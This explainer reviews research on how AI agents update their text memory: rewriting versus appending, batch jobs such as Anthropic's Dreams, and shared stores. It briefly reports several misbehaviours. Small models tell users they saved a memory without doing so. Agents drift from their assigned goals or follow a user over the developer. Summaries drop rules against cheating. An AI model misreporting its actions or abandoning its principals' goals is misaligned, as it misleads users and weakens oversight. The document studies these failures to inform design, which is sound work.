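| 32 | Forced | 56.2% ± 2.6 | 50.4% ± 3.7 | 59.0% ± 4.9 |
| 1 | Optional | 51.4% ± 3.1 | 40.4% ± 4.0 | 49.0% ± 3.4 |
| 8 | Optional | 35.6% ± 2.3 | 46.0% ± 4.5 | 39.8% ± 4.2 |
| 32 | Optional | 58.6% ± 6.0 | 56.2% ± 3.5 | 55.4% ± 4.4 |

The model solved 38.6% (± 3.6) without memory and 76.6% (± 3.1) when the prompt contained the solved puzzles themselves, including the code of each solution.

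When updates were forced, accuracy after 400 puzzles rose with batch size. The difference between batches of 1 and 8 could be chance, but batches of 32 were clearly better than either. Even with batches of 32, the agent scored almost 18 points lower than one that simply kept the solved puzzles. An agent that updated after every puzzle still scored slightly higher than one with no memory, so the main harm from rewriting was losing most of the improvement the agent could have gained from the evidence.

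In the optional mode, however, batches of 8 were clearly worse than batches of 1 after 400 puzzles, and hardly better than no memory. After 100 puzzles, batches of 8 were the worst choice in both modes. The grid therefore supports large batches over small ones, but it doesn't show that every increase in batch size helps.

The freedom to choose also did not reliably improve results. It raised the final score with batches of 1, lowered it with batches of 8 and made little difference with batches of 32. The abstract reports that agents with this choice were twice as accurate as agents in forced mode, but no gain in the grid is close to that large. Elsewhere in the paper, the benefit of the optional mode came almost entirely from the solved puzzles that the agent had kept. When the prompt included only the agent's lessons, accuracy never rose above the level without memory.

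Larger batches both reduce the number of rewrites and give the model more puzzles to compare in each one. A batch of 32 has about five puzzles of each kind on average, compared with one or two in a batch of 8, which makes it easier to tell which puzzles belong together. In forced mode with batches of 8, the model often merged puzzles of different kinds into one lesson.

On ALFWorld's household tasks, one-pass memories also scored 17 to 38 points higher than streamed ones. Memories that covered each type of task separately scored higher than those that mixed the types, so a support agent's batch job might do better if it handled refunds, deliveries and account problems in separate calls.

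### What part of an update does the damage?

Updating memory after each task can harm it in three ways. The model may lose information when it first turns a solved puzzle into a lesson. It may interpret new evidence to fit earlier lessons in its context, including bad ones. It may also damage an existing entry when rewriting it.

The paper traces one entry through a 200-puzzle run. At first, the entry's instructions were to keep the objects inside a frame and, for some puzzles, to mirror them. The model later replaced the mirroring step with one for recolouring, and by the end it had replaced that with a step for moving the objects, instead of adding each new variant alongside the old one.

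To separate the three causes, the researchers streamed the same puzzles in the same order and restricted what the model could see or do during each update. The table shows accuracy after 400 puzzles with forced updates.

| What the model could do | Batches of 1 | Batches of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Add, delete and rewrite lessons | 43.2% | 47.8% |
| Add lessons only | 50.0% | 56.0% |
| Add and delete lessons | 64.0% | 66.0% |
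| Add lessons only, with earlier ones hidden | 70.0% | Memory outgrew the prompt |

The effect of rewriting is clearest when comparing the first and third rows. The model could see and delete earlier lessons in both, but it could rewrite them only in the first. Removing the ability to rewrite raised accuracy by 20.8 points with batches of 1 and by 18.2 points with batches of 8.

Comparing the second and fourth rows isolates the bias from earlier lessons. The model could only add lessons in both, and hiding the earlier ones from it raised accuracy by 20 points with batches of 1.

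In the fourth row, the model has nothing to rewrite and sees no earlier lessons, so it can lose information only in the first compression. Its accuracy was 70.0%, which is 6.6 points below the 76.6% for solved puzzles with code. But when the researchers stored the solved puzzles with the solutions in words instead of code, accuracy was 70.4%. The first compression may therefore do little harm beyond replacing a working program with a description of it.

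In these comparisons, in-place rewriting does about as much damage as bias from earlier lessons, although the paper calls rewriting the most damaging single step. The estimates are rough because the paper gives no spread for the three restricted versions and each of the 50 test puzzles is worth two points. The effects also overlap, since they add up to more than the gap between the first row and the stored puzzles.

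Deletion helped because it removes an entry without changing the others. Compared with only adding lessons, it raised accuracy by 14 points with batches of 1 and by 10 points with batches of 8, and it kept the memory smaller. One bad entry can do a lot of harm when the whole memory is in every prompt. One of the eight workflows in a WebShop memory was to go to the next page of results if no plausible match appeared, with no limit on the number of pages. When the researchers deleted that workflow, GPT-5.4-mini's perfect purchases rose from 7 to 14 out of 50, and its page turns fell from 421 to 181. But the researchers knew which entry to remove, whereas Xiong and colleagues' lenient judge removed good records as well as bad ones.

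Hiding earlier lessons from the model stops a bad lesson from influencing the next one, but the model can no longer tell what the memory already covers. The benefit is large with batches of 1, because a mistake can spread through 400 updates. With batches of 8, there are only 50 updates, and each has more new evidence to weigh against an old mistake. Hiding earlier lessons then lowered accuracy by 2 to 14 points in all four comparisons that the researchers could complete. It also left the memory with nearly five times as many entries, because the model couldn't avoid duplicates, and the text eventually became too long for the prompt. The researchers use hiding to diagnose the problem and don't recommend it for real systems.

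A shop could more easily adopt the third row. A hot-path update would add a short entry without changing existing ones, and a later job would delete wrong or redundant entries.

The harm also depends on how heavily the solver relies on its memory. The researchers used GEPA, a program that improves prompts by trial and error, to improve the instructions for a solver whose memory had been damaged by ten rounds of streaming. Accuracy rose from 47.9% to 66.3% with the memory unchanged. The best prompt instructed the model to work out the rule from the puzzle's own examples first, and to treat stored strategies as tentative hints.

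### How this differs from catastrophic forgetting

When a neural network trains on a new task, it can lose its ability to do an old one, because training changes weights that the old task relied on. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) lists immunity to this problem as an advantage of learning through text. The weights are immune because they stay fixed, but the agent also relies on its memory, and rewriting that memory can destroy useful text.

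*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* gives four reasons to treat this damage as a separate problem from forgetting in neural networks. The damage occurred even when the tasks stayed the same. Mixing kinds of task in one batch made it worse, whereas mixing old and new examples usually protects a network from forgetting. The same evidence produced better or worse memories depending on the update schedule. The damaged memories had also gained false rules, which forgetting can't explain because it would only have removed true ones.

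The first two reasons are fairly convincing. The third is weaker, since a network also does worse learning tasks one after another than learning them together. The paper also found damage that looks much more like ordinary forgetting. Switching to a new kind of puzzle overwrote some of what the memory held about the previous kind.

The distinction affects the choice of remedy. A standard defence against catastrophic forgetting is to keep retraining on old examples. But the streamed memory got worse even though the 19 problems were repeated ten times with correct solutions, so repeating old cases helps little if each repetition leads to another rewrite.

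### Two systems that improved with an update after every task

Dynamic Cheatsheet and ACE both update memory after each task, and their developers report large gains. *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) gives a model a single text memory, which the model revises after every question. The model doesn't see the right answer, so it has to judge what to keep. In a second version, the system retrieves the three most similar past questions, and the model revises its memory before it answers.

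The second version raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24, from 10% to 99%. With the same instructions and an empty memory, accuracy was 19%. Early in the test, GPT-4o wrote a Python program that tried every combination, and it reused the program from then on. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept doing the arithmetic without code and improved only from 12% to 14%. Claude gained more on the 30 questions of a 2024 mathematics competition, where the first version raised its accuracy from 23% to 50%. GPT-4o-mini gained little from either version because it got too few answers right to fill its memory with good strategies.

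The Game of 24 suits frequent rewriting unusually well because one program solves every question. The memory can shrink to a single entry without losing anything useful, as long as that entry is the right one. ARC-AGI Stream has six kinds of puzzle, so the same shrinkage does severe damage there.

In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) report what they call context collapse in a run of Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld. After 60 updates, the memory was 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next update, the model rewrote the whole memory in 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% of an agent without memory. This can happen whenever a model has to reproduce the entire memory, so more updates make it more likely to happen at least once. The paper gives only one example, though, and in its full AppWorld test Dynamic Cheatsheet still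 beat the agent without memory.

ACE, the system they built in response, stores memory as a list and makes small edits to it. After each task, one model call identifies what helped and what went wrong in the trajectory. Another turns these findings into a few short entries, which ordinary code adds to the list, so no model ever rewrites the whole memory. Each entry has an identifier and two counters for how often it proved helpful or harmful. The software also removes near-duplicates, either after each update or when the list no longer fits in the prompt. After the failed refund, ACE might add the 14-day limit as a new entry and leave the exact wording of the shop's other rules unchanged. The old 30-day rule would also stay until something removed it.

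The table shows average scores on AppWorld with DeepSeek-V3.1.

| System | Average score |
|---|---|
| No memory | 42.4% |
| Training examples in the prompt | 46.0% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | 51.9% |
| ACE, starting from an empty memory | 56.1% |
| ACE, starting from a memory built on training tasks | 59.5% |

ACE also built a better memory when it went through the training tasks up to five times, updating after each task, than when it went through them once (59.4% against 56.8%, before any updates during the test). So repeated updates don't always damage memory.

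But ACE depends on good feedback. On a test of labelling financial documents, it raised accuracy from 70.7% to 76.7% when it could see the right answer after each attempt, and lowered accuracy to 67.3% when it couldn't. Zhang and colleagues suggest that misleading signals had polluted the memory.

### Longer runs, other systems and newer models

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* ran seven systems, including ACE and Dynamic Cheatsheet, for 400 steps. The table shows how many points each had fallen from its best score by the end.

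| System | AppWorld, GPT-5.4-mini | AppWorld, Claude Sonnet 5 | WebShop, GPT-5.4-mini | WebShop, Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 50 | 10 | 17.6 | 7.6 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 14 | 4 | 6.4 | 3.3 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | 20 | 14 | 16.0 | 5.0 |
| LangMem | 14 | 10 | 21.1 | 0 |
| Letta | 12 | 12 | 8.5 | 0.9 |
| Mem0 | 6 | 20 | 9.0 | 2.6 |
| ProPlay | 24 | 6 | 9.6 | 0.6 |

On WebShop with Claude Sonnet 5, LangMem didn't decline, and Letta and ProPlay lost less than a point. On ScienceWorld with GPT-5.4-mini, five systems lost between 6 and 20 points. ProPlay lost nothing, but only because it had never improved, and Dynamic Cheatsheet ran out of tokens before the end.

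This measure exaggerates small declines. A final score can't be above the best score, so a system whose accuracy only fluctuates will also appear to get worse. If scores varied at random around a constant level with a standard deviation of 4 points, the best of five would exceed the last by nearly 5 points on average. Many of the declines with Claude Sonnet 5 are no larger than that. ACE's 50-point fall is far too large to be random variation, and it shows that updating a list through small edits doesn't always prevent damage.

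The average decline was smaller with Claude Sonnet 5 than with GPT-5.4-mini (11 points versus 20 on AppWorld, and 3 versus 13 on WebShop). A better model may write better lessons, or it may have benefited less from memory and so had less of that benefit to lose.

In another test, a coding agent called OpenCode had full control of memory and could inspect, revise and delete entries. It ran on ARC-AGI Stream with four recent models, each at its highest reasoning setting.

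| Model | No memory | Best score | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models reached their best score within the first 128 steps. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro finished 10 points (five of the 50 puzzles) below their no-memory scores. GLM 5.2 matched its no-memory score, and Claude Sonnet 5 finished eight points above its own, although the paper's caption to these results says that every model fell to its no-memory level or below.

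Long prompts probably aren't the main cause. Lengthening the prompt from 99,000 to 790,000 tokens with unsolved puzzles lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy only from 28.2% to 24.6%. This doesn't rule out some harm from the first 99,000 tokens.

The damage also depends on which model rewrites the memory. On ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-27B completed 41 of 48 tasks with a starting memory written by GPT-5.4. After GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, had rewritten that memory 200 times, Qwen3.5-27B completed only 22, compared with 19 without memory. By then, 21 of the 38 entries began with advice to switch on a desk lamp, which only 8 of the 48 tasks required. A company that uses a cheap model for memory updates could damage a good memory in the same way.

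The strongest current models have not been tested on this question. Claude Opus 5 was run only on a version of the padding test, where it wrote no lessons. The paper has no results for Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol, two of the models on which Nakayashiki found no large effect from an unlucky lesson. These models may also be better at deciding when to leave an entry alone, but GPT-5.5's decline is a reason not to assume so.

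### Do the findings conflict?

Much of the apparent conflict comes from different comparisons. Suzgun et al. and Zhang et al. mainly compare an agent with memory to one without. The ARC-AGI Stream experiments also compare it to an agent that keeps the same evidence in another form. An agent that updates its memory after every puzzle can beat the agent without memory but not the one that keeps the evidence in another form, as happened when GPT-5.4 was forced to update.

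The length and variety of the task stream also matter. On ScienceWorld, streamed memory was most useful after about 20 steps, so a short test could show a gain where a longer one would show a loss. But length alone isn't enough to cause damage. Dynamic Cheatsheet brought GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet close to 100% on 250 equation puzzles, although a single program again solved all of them, and support work is much more varied.

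The two papers do report conflicting results on past examples. In the ACE experiments, putting training examples in the prompt helped far less than ACE. In the later paper's ALFWorld tests with GPT-5.4-mini, summaries of past trajectories raised success from 52% to 91%, while ACE raised it only to 75%. In its AppWorld tests, some version of ACE outperformed the stored trajectories for two of the four models.

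Differences in set-up could explain this. The later paper's AppWorld memories drew on attempts by GPT-4o and Qwen3.5-27B, whereas ACE normally learns from the agent's own attempts. The later paper's stored AppWorld trajectories were also prose summaries written by a language model, one per task. Their success is therefore evidence against merging and rewriting lessons from many tasks, but weaker evidence against writing a short note after each task and leaving it unchanged.

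## What can go wrong when an agent learns in the middle of a task?

If an agent keeps running into the same problem within one task, a lesson written at the end comes too late to help with that task. Suppose a manufacturer recalls a lamp, and the shop asks its support agent to refund and email 40 customers in one long task. The payments system has just started requiring order numbers that begin with "UK-". It rejects the first refund, and the agent needs three extra tool calls to work out the new format. If the agent then uses that format for the other 39 customers, it avoids another 117 calls.

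An agent often doesn't need a memory store to learn from a failed call in the middle of a task, because the call and the fix both stay in its context window. A written note becomes useful when the task no longer fits in the window or when several agents share the work.

In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) found 1,403 errors in 1,259 trajectories from computer and web tasks. The agents recovered from 725 of these errors without help, typically within two or three steps. After recovering from one error, agents recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type in the same task, but from only 47.5% of later errors of other types. The agents may have reused their earlier fixes, or the repeated errors may have been easier to fix, since a type of error that an agent has already fixed once is probably one of the easier types. The study didn't compare these recovery rates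 with the rates after a failed recovery.

### Judging a step before the task is over

An agent that takes notes during a task doesn't yet know how the task will end. In Duan and colleagues' data, agents still failed 40% of the tasks in which they recovered from every error. Many of their fixes may have been sound, but an agent that recorded each one as part of a successful method would often have been wrong.

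The agent may also not know why a step worked. If it adds the "UK-" prefix, waits a minute and then retries successfully, it can't tell whether the prefix solved the problem or a brief outage ended. It could find out with one call by trying the old format on the next customer, but few steps are that easy to test. If the agent words an email differently and the customer doesn't complain, it may never learn whether the wording helped.

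It's also hard to tell which errors deserve a note. Duan and colleagues trained a program to predict, from the five steps up to an error, whether the agent would recover from it. The program was right in about 75% of test cases, compared with 61% for always predicting recovery.

A new rule can also conflict with steps the agent has already taken. Suppose the agent has promised all 40 customers a refund and paid 25 of them when the payments system starts enforcing the 14-day limit. If the agent adopts the new rule at once, it will break its promise to some of the remaining 15, after paying others who were just as late. The limit may not apply to recalled goods. The agent should pause and ask staff.

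Models often adopt a new goal without revising earlier work. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) put agents in charge of a simulated share portfolio. In one test, the instructions were to minimise emissions for 32 steps and then switch to pursuing profit. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, ran the portfolio for the first 42 steps, and then a newer model took over for another 10. Most of the newer models recognised that the goal was now profit and invested new money accordingly, but they kept the low-emission shares they had inherited, although their instructions covered the whole budget. Only GPT-5.1 consistently corrected the whole portfolio.

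### Do mistakes in the context cause more mistakes?

Everything the agent has done so far, including its errors, normally stays in its context. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether those errors make further errors more likely. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. On every turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. They filled the earlier turns with made-up answers, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100. An answer counted as correct if it updated the previous total properly, even if that total was wrong.

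Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were nearly perfect on turn 100 when the history contained no errors. Their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Larger models coped better with long histories, but not with histories that contained errors. This is probably because training teaches a model to continue text plausibly, and the most plausible continuation of a series of wrong sums is another wrong sum.

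Errors could add up if each one makes later ones more likely. In a hypothetical example, an agent with a 1% chance of error at each step makes an average of one error over 100 steps. If every earlier error adds two percentage points to that chance, the average rises to about three. The effect changes how many errors follow the first one, but not how soon the first one comes.

Sinha and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when models used thinking, meaning they reasoned at length before answering. With thinking switched on, Qwen3 models were just as accurate on turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers.

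Thinking gave much less protection in *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Eleven reasoning models attempted problems either from scratch or after reading one or two wrong solutions, which they were told to check first. The table shows accuracy for five of these models, averaged over four sets of competition mathematics problems.

| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
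|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.8% | 94.0% | 94.2% |
| GPT-5 | 86.0% | 83.1% | 82.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.7% | 46.8% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.1% | 36.2% | 35.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.7% | 17.5% | 21.1% |

The two commercial models lost only two or three points. But the researchers had picked problems of medium difficulty for the open-weight models, so the problems may have been too easy to reveal much harm to Gemini 3 Pro. Labelling the draft as wrong in the prompt didn't restore the open-weight models' accuracy on most benchmarks.

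The Qwen3 models could ignore their earlier bad answers in the running-total task, but Cheng and colleagues made models read and check the flawed drafts. An agent in the middle of a refund job usually has to consult its earlier steps, so the experiment with drafts is probably the better guide. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) also found that both reasoning and ordinary models were less accurate after earlier mistakes in the same answer. That evidence is weaker because a hard problem causes mistakes both early and late.

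Commercial models can still do badly when nothing indicates that an earlier answer was wrong. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on coding problems that each model had initially failed. When the conversation contained the same wrong solution five times, accuracy fell by 36% on average. In three small open-weight models, the harm grew almost steadily as the number of repeated mistakes rose from one to five.

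A support agent usually gets an error message when a tool call fails, but a small model may repeat the call anyway. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured how likely six models were to do this. When the models chose among four candidate calls, the probability of choosing the failed one rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after the call and its error message entered the context. Most of the rise remained when a neutral reply replaced the error message, so the models were mainly copying the text of the call. These models have at most 1.7 billion parameters, far fewer than a typical commercial agent's model, and the effect may be much smaller in larger models.

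Gumaan's results suggest how to write a note during a task. Replacing the failed call with a description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect, but an instruction not to repeat the call didn't reduce it. Deleting the failed attempt made exact repeats more common, because the model was back in the context that had produced the error. For the lamp recall, "Order numbers need the UK- prefix" would be a better note than a copy of the rejected call.

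Agents may also be more likely to correct a mistake that doesn't look like their own. In *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), models rarely corrected a false claim in their own reasoning, but often corrected the same claim when it appeared as a message from a user, a tool or a memory. An agent might therefore catch more of its errors by moving its working assumptions into a memory note and checking that note.

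Sinha and colleagues found that showing models only the most recent turns also reduced mistakes. This suits a running total, where only the last total matters, but the support agent would lose track of its promises to customers. Asking models to recheck their work on every turn had mixed results, partly because the checking filled the context window.

### Wrong notes about the goal

A mistake about the goal can do more harm than a mistake about one customer's refund, because it can affect every later step. Researchers call the gradual loss of the original goal "goal drift". *Technical Report* (2025), an early evaluation, found some drift in all the agents it tested. Drift was stronger in long tasks with pressure towards a competing goal, and the report linked it to agents' increasing tendency to copy patterns from their context as it grew.

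Newer models are better at resisting direct pressure. Menon and colleagues told agents to maximise profit while messages in the simulation urged them to cut emissions. Over 30 steps, only GPT-4o-mini drifted from its goal. When other models took over one of its drifted runs, Qwen3-235B and the non-thinking version of Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted too, though they hadn't on their own. The thinking versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to it consistently. The test used a single drifted run, repeated 10 times per model, so another run might give a different ranking. Still, a team that starts long tasks with a cheap model and finishes them with a better one can't assume that the better model will notice a wrong goal.

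How well a model resists also depends on the competing goal. GPT-5 mini resisted pressure in the stock market setting, but in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) it was the most likely of three coding models to break its instructions under pressure to favour privacy or security.

Agents can lose instructions without any outside pressure. When a long task fills the context window, many systems replace the history with a summary (compaction). This is a within-task update because every later step depends on the summary. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) tested three frontier models on long coding and research tasks. On one benchmark, the first summary omitted an average of about a third of the task's rules against cheating, and later summaries lost more. Yet for the two models with the largest context windows, compacting earlier or later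 made no measurable difference to task scores. A team that tracked only its success rate would therefore probably miss the lost rules.

*Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) measured a similar loss with 20 project constraints, each mentioned once in conversation. On average, 91% survived one round of summarising, 62% survived two and 46% survived three. The constraints were deliberately unusual, such as a limit of 73 milliseconds instead of 100, and agents that lost them used the common default. The paper proposes a rival way to store facts, so a hard test helps its case. A shop can avoid most of this risk by keeping its rules outside the conversation and adding their original text back after each summary.

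A wrong note about the state of the task can do similar harm. If the agent records that it has refunded customer 26 when the refund failed, it will skip that customer. Checking the payments system before moving on is safer than trusting the note.

A larger context window won't necessarily prevent such failures. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, describes results from Vending-Bench, in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model fell into a loop in some runs and rarely recovered. These breakdowns were not clearly linked to how full the context window was.

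### When several agents share a store

Suppose five agents split the 40 refunds and share one memory store. The first agent reads the 30-day rule and starts work. The second sees a rejected refund and changes the rule to 14 days, and the third reads the new version. Customers with identical claims then get different answers. If the second agent deletes the old rule before it adds the new one, an agent that reads the store in between will find no limit.

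Agents can also build on each other's errors. In *Persistent Memory*, part of the documentation for the Hermes agent, Nous Research warns users not to run two agents on the same memory files. Each would load the other's notes and add to them, until the memory held things that neither agent nor the user had written. Nous Research recommends giving each agent its own memory, or using an external memory service if they have to share.

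A system can prevent some of these conflicts by checking for changes before it writes. When Hermes proposes an edit and a person approves it later, the software applies the edit only if the entry hasn't changed since the proposal. This prevents overwriting, but it doesn't help an agent that has already acted on the old entry. The software should also replace a rule in a single operation, so that other agents always see either the old version or the new one.

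### Keeping the memory a task started with

Hermes avoids changing the rules mid-task by using a snapshot. At the start of a session, it copies two short memory files into the system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of the model's input. If the agent edits its memory during the session, Hermes saves the edit to disk immediately but doesn't update the system prompt until the next session. Moltis, another agent program, lets users choose between a snapshot like this and "live-reload", which reads the memory file again before every turn.

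The agent's standing rules therefore stay the same throughout the task. Agents that start together share the same rules, and anyone who reviews a bad trajectory can tell which version of memory the agent had.

Nous Research gives performance as its reason for the design. With prompt caching, providers can store the processed beginning of a prompt and reuse it on the next call. This works only up to the first change in the text, and memory sits near the top. Suppose a task has 40 steps, each adding 1,000 tokens to the history. With fixed memory, the model processes 40,000 new tokens in total and reuses the rest. If the memory changes before every step, the model has to process the whole history each time, or about 820,000 tokens in total. A single change halfway through would add only about 20,000, so keeping memory fixed saves a lot of processing only for agents that would otherwise edit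 it often.

The agent can still learn within the task despite the snapshot, because the memory tool's replies show the current contents of the store and stay in the conversation, as do the agent's errors. But the outdated rule also stays in the system prompt, where it contradicts the newer note. If compaction drops the note, only the outdated rule remains.

Other running tasks don't receive the correction. If one of the five agents discovers the "UK-" prefix, the other four still have to find it. On messaging platforms, a Hermes session can last for weeks, and the agent uses the same snapshot throughout. Nous Research advises users to start a new session when they finish a task, change the subject or begin a new day. Small models sometimes tell the user that they have saved something without calling the memory tool, and because the snapshot doesn't change during a session, the user may discover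 this only in the next one.

Live reload gets new text into the prompt sooner, but the agent may not follow it. In another test by Menon and colleagues, agents pursued profit for 15 steps before the researchers rewrote the system prompt to make low emissions the goal. GPT and Gemini models reliably switched to the new goal, while Qwen3-235B and the non-thinking version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to. For an urgent correction, such as withdrawing a faulty refund rule, it would be safer to stop tasks that are in progress and restart them with the new memory.

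### What can an agent safely change?

Many notes are useful only until the task ends. LangChain separates short-term memory, which belongs to one conversation, from long-term memory, which other conversations can also read. The agent reads its short-term memory at the start of each step. The list of customers already paid belongs there. If it were saved in long-term memory, the agent might skip the same people in a later recall task. Nous Research similarly advises against saving temporary file paths and one-off debugging details, but recommends saving corrections and lasting facts about the agent's environment.

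A change to memory is fairly safe mid-task if it records something the agent observed, or if the agent can easily undo any actions it takes because of the change. Changes that go beyond the evidence or alter the agent's purpose should wait until the task is over.

| Proposed change | What to do during the task |
|---|---|
| "The payments system rejected an order number without the UK- prefix" | Save it, with the date |
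| "Try the UK- prefix on the next order" | Use it, and drop it if it fails |
| "Customers 1 to 25 have their refunds" | Keep it until the task ends, and check it against the payments system |
| "All refunds now end after 14 days" | Save the evidence, and leave the rule for later review |
| "Keep refund costs as low as possible" | Leave the goal alone unless staff change it |
| "Refunds above £500 no longer need approval" | Refuse, and refer it to staff |

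The rejected order number is an episodic record, while the 14-day rule is a lesson. Like the store-credit rule, it could stop the agent from trying the refunds that would prove the rule wrong.

Permissions need the most protection because a request to change them may come from someone who would benefit. Models don't reliably put the developer's instructions first. Menon and colleagues gave models a profit goal in the system prompt, then a user message asking for low emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini kept to the profit goal in every run, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and the non-thinking Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly did what the user asked. The shop should therefore enforce its £500 limit in the payments system, where nothing the agent writes to memory can change it.

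## What can a batch update check, and how can it still fail?

Leaving the 14-day rule for later review is worthwhile only if the review can check something the support agent couldn't. According to *The components of agent memory* (2026), from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, an agent has to decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next. A nightly job runs later, so it can read all 20 of the day's refund tasks. If the payments system accepted every refund within 14 days and rejected every later one, that is much better evidence for the new limit than a single rejection at 21 days.

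The job can also find entries that contradict each other and search the log for the newer evidence. It can wait for late outcomes too. If most reopened tickets come back within three days, a job that reads only trajectories at least three days old will include most of the reopenings. However, the wait adds 60 wrong refund answers. Reading each trajectory twice, on the first night and again three days later, avoids that delay but roughly doubles the reading.

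An immediate write can have most of the same checks, at a price.

| Check | Can an immediate write have it? | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing many trajectories | Only with earlier ones | A log search and a longer prompt for each write |
| Waiting for late outcomes | No, though a later job can withdraw the entry | Harm until then |
| Finding contradictions | Yes, among entries that a search finds | An extra model call for each write |
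| Testing on held-out tasks | Yes | A full set of test runs for each write |
| Releasing to a few tasks first | Yes | Many small trials at once, each with little data |
| Restoring the old version | Yes | Storage for old versions |

Testing on held-out tasks, which the job didn't read when it wrote the new memory, is the check that most favours batches, because the number of test runs grows with the number of releases. With a set of 100 held-out tasks, testing one nightly batch takes 100 runs. Testing five separate writes a day takes 500 runs, more than twice the agent's real workload of 200 tasks a day, and testing a write after every task takes 20,000.

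Restoring an old version of a memory is easy with either timing. In Anthropic's hosted service for agents, every change to an entry creates a new version. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* says the service keeps each version for 30 days, and recent versions of current entries for longer. The service has no restore command, so a developer retrieves the old text and writes it back. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* says an audit log shows which agent and session each memory came from. A developer can therefore undo one bad immediate write and leave everything else alone, which is harder after a batch has rewritten the whole store.

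### Anthropic's Dreams

Anthropic offers a batch update for the same service, called "dreaming". According to its documentation, *Dreams*, the update exists because the writes agents make to memory as they work are local and incremental, which lets duplicates, contradictions and outdated entries accumulate.

A dream takes one memory store and the transcripts of 1 to 100 past sessions. A Claude model merges duplicates, replaces outdated or contradicted entries with the latest value, and adds new insights. The results go into a separate output store, so the original never changes. The developer can review the output and attach it to future sessions, or discard it. Tasks already running keep the old memory because a session's stores are fixed when it starts.

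The support agent handles 200 tasks a day, so one dream, which is limited to 100 sessions, can't cover them all. The shop could run two dreams in a row, feeding the output of the first into the second, but that would rewrite the memory twice a night. It could also pick the 100 most informative sessions, such as those with rejected refunds or staff corrections, but a sample made up mostly of failures could make a brief outage look like a rule.

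The separate store can also fall behind the original. A dream typically takes between a few minutes and a few hours, and the agent may keep writing to the original while it runs. In two hours the agent would finish about 17 tasks. Any entries from those tasks would probably be missing from the output, so the shop would have to copy them over before switching.

Replacing a contradicted entry with the latest value works well for a changed refund limit. During an outage, though, the latest value may be "Refunds to debit cards fail," which stops being true when the outage ends. A reviewer could catch that error, but at 30 seconds per entry, reviewing a store of 500 entries takes more than four hours. The documentation doesn't describe any test of the new store on actual tasks, so a developer who wants one has to build it. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), the launch announcement,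 says that dreaming can also update memory without review.

Evidence that dreaming helps comes mainly from Anthropic and its customers. Anthropic's announcement says that task completion rates at Harvey, a company that makes AI for legal work, rose about sixfold in Harvey's own tests. It doesn't give the starting rate, the number of tasks or a comparison with ordinary memory. Anthropic also quotes Rakuten, an online retailer, as saying that it cut first-pass errors by 97% with memory that agents write as they work. These company claims cover both batch updates and updates made during work, but they can't show which is better.

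A batch update can check notes against the original session logs, as one case shows. *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's research, describes Claude playing a Pokémon game with a wrong note about a building's position. The note repeatedly led it into the same trap. During a dream, the model compared its notes with the logs, found the mistake and corrected it, and Claude later got past that part of the game. The correction was possible because the logs still held the evidence. If the model had read only its notes, it would have had no reason to doubt this one.

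Dreaming was still a research preview in November 2026. In June, Anthropic's *Dreams* listed three supported models and told developers to request access. By November it listed ten. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents* warned during the limited preview that changes could break customers' software with a week's notice. Dreams cost the standard price per token, so the bill grows roughly in proportion to the number and length of the sessions. A failed or cancelled dream leaves a partly written output store, so software that switches stores automatically should check for one before switching.

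### OpenAI's "dreaming" in ChatGPT

OpenAI also uses the word "dreaming" for a ChatGPT feature, and its *Dreaming* describes how that feature developed. From April 2024, ChatGPT saved memories only during a conversation, usually when the user asked. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process that learned from many past chats. The latest version, which Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works* dates to June 2026, can work without the older saved memories.

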